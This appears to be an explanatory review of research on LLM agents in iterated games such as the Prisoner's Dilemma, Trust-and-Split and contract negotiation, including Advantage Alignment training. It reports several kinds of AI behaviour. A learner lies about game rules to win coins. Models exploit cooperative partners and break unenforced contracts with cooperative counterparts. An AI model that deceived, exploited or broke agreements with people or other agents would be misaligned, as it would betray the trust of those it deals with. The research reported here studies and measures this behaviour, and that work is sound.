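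The habit would be useful whether or not it arose by luck. Against Always Defect, the total-payoff model would earn 0 per round, one point below its security payoff, while the duty model would stay near 1. But a random opponent cannot test whether a model resists exploitation, because it does not look for weaknesses or respond to retaliation. Against a random opponent, a constant cooperator averages 1.5 per round, above the security payoff, although the opponent averages 3.5.

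### A value or a label?

Some of this training taught the models about words and positions on the page. The new action names did little harm. But when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original names, so that "action2" meant cooperate, the selfishly trained model looked very moral and the morally trained ones looked worse, apparently because the models had learned which word to say.

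The layout of the payoff table also mattered. Swapping only its rows or only its columns changed little. Swapping both put the option to cooperate in the corner where the option to defect had been. The selfish models then chose to cooperate about as often as they had previously chosen to defect, and they cooperated more often than the duty and total-payoff models.

Other changes to the prompt disrupted the models' play less. They played similarly when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences. In a story without numbers about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, their choices were closer to random, but the selfish model still leaned toward letting the other person clean. The duty model also favoured "action3" in prompts that offered a choice of two actions in an unspecified game. It may have treated this as the cooperative move, or it may have learned to pick the lower number.

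Cooperation under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how such a model will treat an opponent described in another. Gemma2-2b-it is very small, and a larger model might learn the idea rather than the label. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked examples that included the reasoning behind each choice, which may teach the idea better.

### Training that anticipates how the opponent will learn

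*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, November 2025) takes a quite different approach. Each model's reward is just its own payoff, and the method changes how the model learns from that reward.

They first confirmed that ordinary training fails. When they trained open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to raise their own payoffs, all the models ended up greedy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in two bargaining games. The models had been more cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma before this training.

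Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks, adds one term to the ordinary learning rule. An "advantage" measures how much better than expected a game goes for a player after a particular move. The method then works like this:

1. Estimate the advantage of each move for the agent and for its opponent. Piche and colleagues do this by comparing games that start from the same random conditions.
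2. For each round, add up the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, with recent ones counting more. The sum is positive if things have been going well for the agent.
3. Multiply the sum by the current move's advantage for the opponent.
4. Add the result to the move's advantage for the agent. If the total is positive, make the move more likely, and if it is negative, make it less likely.

In symbols, with player 1 as the agent, the weight on its move in round t is

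A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k.

Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. At β = 0 the rule is ordinary selfish learning.

Suppose γ = 0.90 and β = 1, and cooperating now is 1 point worse than average for the agent and 2 points better for the opponent. Ordinary learning gives cooperation a weight of −1, which discourages it. If the previous round went 1 point better than expected for the agent, the new term adds 0.90 × 2 × 0.90 = 1.62, so the total is 0.62 and cooperation is encouraged. If that round went 1 point worse than expected, the term subtracts 1.62 and the total is −2.62. The agent therefore learns to help the opponent only after rounds that went well for the agent.

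The formula follows from the assumption that the opponent chooses a move more often the more reward it expects from it. If the agent treats the opponent well after moves that helped the agent, the opponent will expect more reward from those moves and make them more often. Reciprocity therefore emerges from self-interest and some foresight about how the opponent learns, even though the reward has no term for kindness, fairness or duty.

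### Payoffs against a selfishly trained model

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Alibaba, in eight runs per game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it learned to cooperate with itself and with Always Cooperate, and it lost only the first round to Always Defect.

In their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in every round. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. The players send each other a message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in all, they receive shares in proportion to their requests.

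The players' combined payoff is highest when they tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, which averages 50 points each per round. A player who always asks for all ten coins gets at least five, which guarantees an average of 27.5 points per round. The next table uses this as the security payoff. Piche and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment with selfish training and with training on the sum of both players' payoffs.

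| How the model was trained | Earns with its own kind | Earns with a selfishly trained model | Selfish model earns | Shortfall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 | 10.0 | 33.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 |

Advantage Alignment removed most of the exploitation. The model trained on summed payoffs earned 32.4 points per round less against the selfish model than against models trained the same way. The selfish model earned 50.6, barely more than the 49.9 that two cooperators each earn.

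The better test is whether an opponent can learn to exploit the trained model. Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment model and trained a new selfish learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating because that earned it the most reward. They also trained a small learner against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model that OpenAI released in 2025, set to low reasoning effort. This learner steadily took more at GPT-OSS-120B's expense. It sometimes told GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock, claimed the coins on that basis, and got them. A single run against GPT-5 Nano, also from 2025, had the same result.

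Models trained with Advantage Alignment, however, earn about 8 points less per round with each other than models trained on summed payoffs do. Piche and colleagues report that two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. The observed average would result if those two runs earned 27.5 and the other six about 46, so the shortfall in the successful runs may be only about half as large. The models also take some advantage of kind partners, earning 44.9 against models trained on summed payoffs, which earn 37.1. Training that rewards a model only for its own payoff gives it no reason to spare an opponent that never retaliates.

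When the method left out practice against older versions of the model, the model turned greedy in the bargaining game without messages. When it left out the comparison between matched games, the model learned little in Trust-and-Split. Another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, was trained with the same settings, and its output became garbled in all three runs. Training requires access to the opponent's rewards, but the finished model plays without them. Prompting an untrained model to play something like Tit for Tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in the two bargaining games.

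### How models treat a defector without such training

Some early chatbots were easy to exploit. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 (2022) and Llama 2 (2023) cooperated more than people do in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected only occasionally. GPT-4 (2023), by contrast, defected in every remaining round after its opponent defected a single time.

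More recent models differ even more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reported results for 25 models, mostly in ten-round games whose length the models knew. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 was one of ten games that tested cooperation. This table shows how often some of the models cooperated in those ten games, depending on the opponent's last move.

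| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first four come close to conditional cooperation, and Always Defect would gain little from them. If Claude Opus 4.6 behaves in the Prisoner's Dilemma as it does on average, it would cooperate with a constant defector about 1.4 times in ten rounds, once in the first round and then 4.5% of the time in later rounds. This would lower its payoff by 0.14 points per round. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini are even safer from exploitation, but they rarely earn the payoff for mutual cooperation.

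Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more with an opponent that defects. Affonso writes that this pattern matches no known heuristic or equilibrium strategy. A moderate kindness weight produces a difference in the same direction when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. But an agent with such a weight, if it were fixed, would cooperate with defectors every time, while Llama does so 22% of the time.

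Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and likens them to grim trigger, while placing Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 nearer to Tit for Tat. The rates in the table cannot support that distinction, because both strategies defect right after the opponent defects. They differ once the opponent cooperates again, when Tit for Tat resumes cooperating and grim trigger keeps defecting, but the rates combine those rounds with all the others. The figures for the newest models also come from a single game against each fixed opponent.

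The models differ more clearly in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, when nobody could punish a defection any more, whereas Gemini 3 Pro never did. An opponent that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects on a cooperator would average 3.2 points per round, while the cooperator would average 2.7. This counts as exploitation if measured by the gap between the two players' payoffs, but there is no shortfall, since the cooperator still averages well above the security payoff of 1.

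Retaliation can also go wrong when a model misjudges its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from 2025. The model played 30 rounds against fixed opponents and could see the last ten. The researchers interrupted its written reasoning after each sentence and prompted it to identify the kind of opponent it was facing.

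The model identified Always Defect and defected against it. It also eventually identified Always Cooperate and then exploited it. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the other 23. Against Tit for Tat, it concluded almost half of the rounds by misidentifying its opponent. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had identified Tit for Tat correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer.

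The researchers found that as mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook a Tit for Tat partner for Always Defect. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the two strategies look identical, and the model could tell them apart only by trying to cooperate. The selfish Q-learner in the 2023 study also failed with Tit for Tat. A suspicious agent that is safe from exploitation can go the whole game without discovering that its partner is willing to cooperate.

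In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (April 2026), Yao, Chen and Zhang describe retaliation as a change in how much an agent cares about others' payoffs. Their agents, based on Google's Gemini Pro, shared out a resource or chose how much to produce for a market. Yao and colleagues fitted a reward that included the agent's own payoff and a weight on the others' payoffs, much like the kindness weight w. The weight shrank as the end of the game approached and fell to near zero right after an opponent stopped cooperating. But the prompt they give for the resource game includes instructions to try to cooperate and to punish exploitation, so some of this behaviour may be obedience.

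### The same model as victim and exploiter

A model's behavior in one game may be a poor predictor of its behavior in the next. In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five models play the Diner's Dilemma for ten rounds. The players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. A player can guarantee itself 2 by always ordering the expensive meal. Before ordering, the players announce what they intend to order, but they can then order something else.

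Five copies of Llama-4-Maverick ordered the cheap meal almost every time and averaged 2.99 points. When Shi and colleagues put one copy, which announced first, with four copies of GPT-5.2, it averaged 0.82 and the others 2.37. With four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. These payoffs imply that it ordered the cheap meal in about half of the rounds with Claude, even though the others kept ordering the expensive one. The gap in payoffs lasted for all ten rounds.

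Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models interpreted the announcements. Llama acted as though the others' promises were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude did not. Llama lost even more when it announced last, after receiving everyone else's announcements.

Llama's results resemble those of the kind agents in the 2023 study, which also did very well together and badly with selfish partners. Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour is more surprising, because it was the most cooperative model in Affonso's tests but took part in the exploitation here. The prompt told every player to maximise its own outcome, and a player in a group of five cannot retaliate against just one opponent. Either could explain the change, so "cooperative" at best describes how a model behaves in a particular game with particular instructions.

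The newest models in these studies seem better at protecting themselves than at keeping agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (August 2026), Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues had models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks without enforcement. They compared the models with three programs. One always keeps the contract, another exploits a partner that keeps it, and the third applies conditional cooperation, keeping the contract until it detects a breach and then protecting itself.

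When a partner broke the contract immediately, the models defected in return in 89.5–100% of the relevant games, though Claude Opus 5 was slow to react. But they also broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16–90% of games, even when the terms were easy to meet. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to defect, or described institutions that would make defection unattractive, the rate fell to 2.8–13.1%, but the models earned considerably less.

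### Who would choose a moral model?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, raise the more basic objection that moral training works only if developers or users choose it, and selfish ones may not. In their experiments from April 2026, all six recent models, including models from the Gemini 3 family, always defected in one-shot dilemmas. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but much less when the models faced varying partners. Two other changes to the game worked better: contracts that pay players for cooperating, and a mediator to which players can delegate their decision.

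The payoffs from Trust-and-Split show how much the objection depends on the kind of training. If two developers care only about the points their models earn, and each chooses between summed payoffs and selfish training, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Selfish training earns more whether the other developer uses summed payoffs (50.6 points against 49.9) or selfish training (27.5 against 17.5).

Two developers choosing between Advantage Alignment and selfish training face a Stag Hunt. If the other developer uses Advantage Alignment, a developer earns 41.6 by using it too and 30.0 by training selfishly. If the other trains selfishly, the payoffs are 26.2 and 27.5. A selfish developer therefore earns more on average by choosing Advantage Alignment if the chance that the other will do the same is above about 10%.
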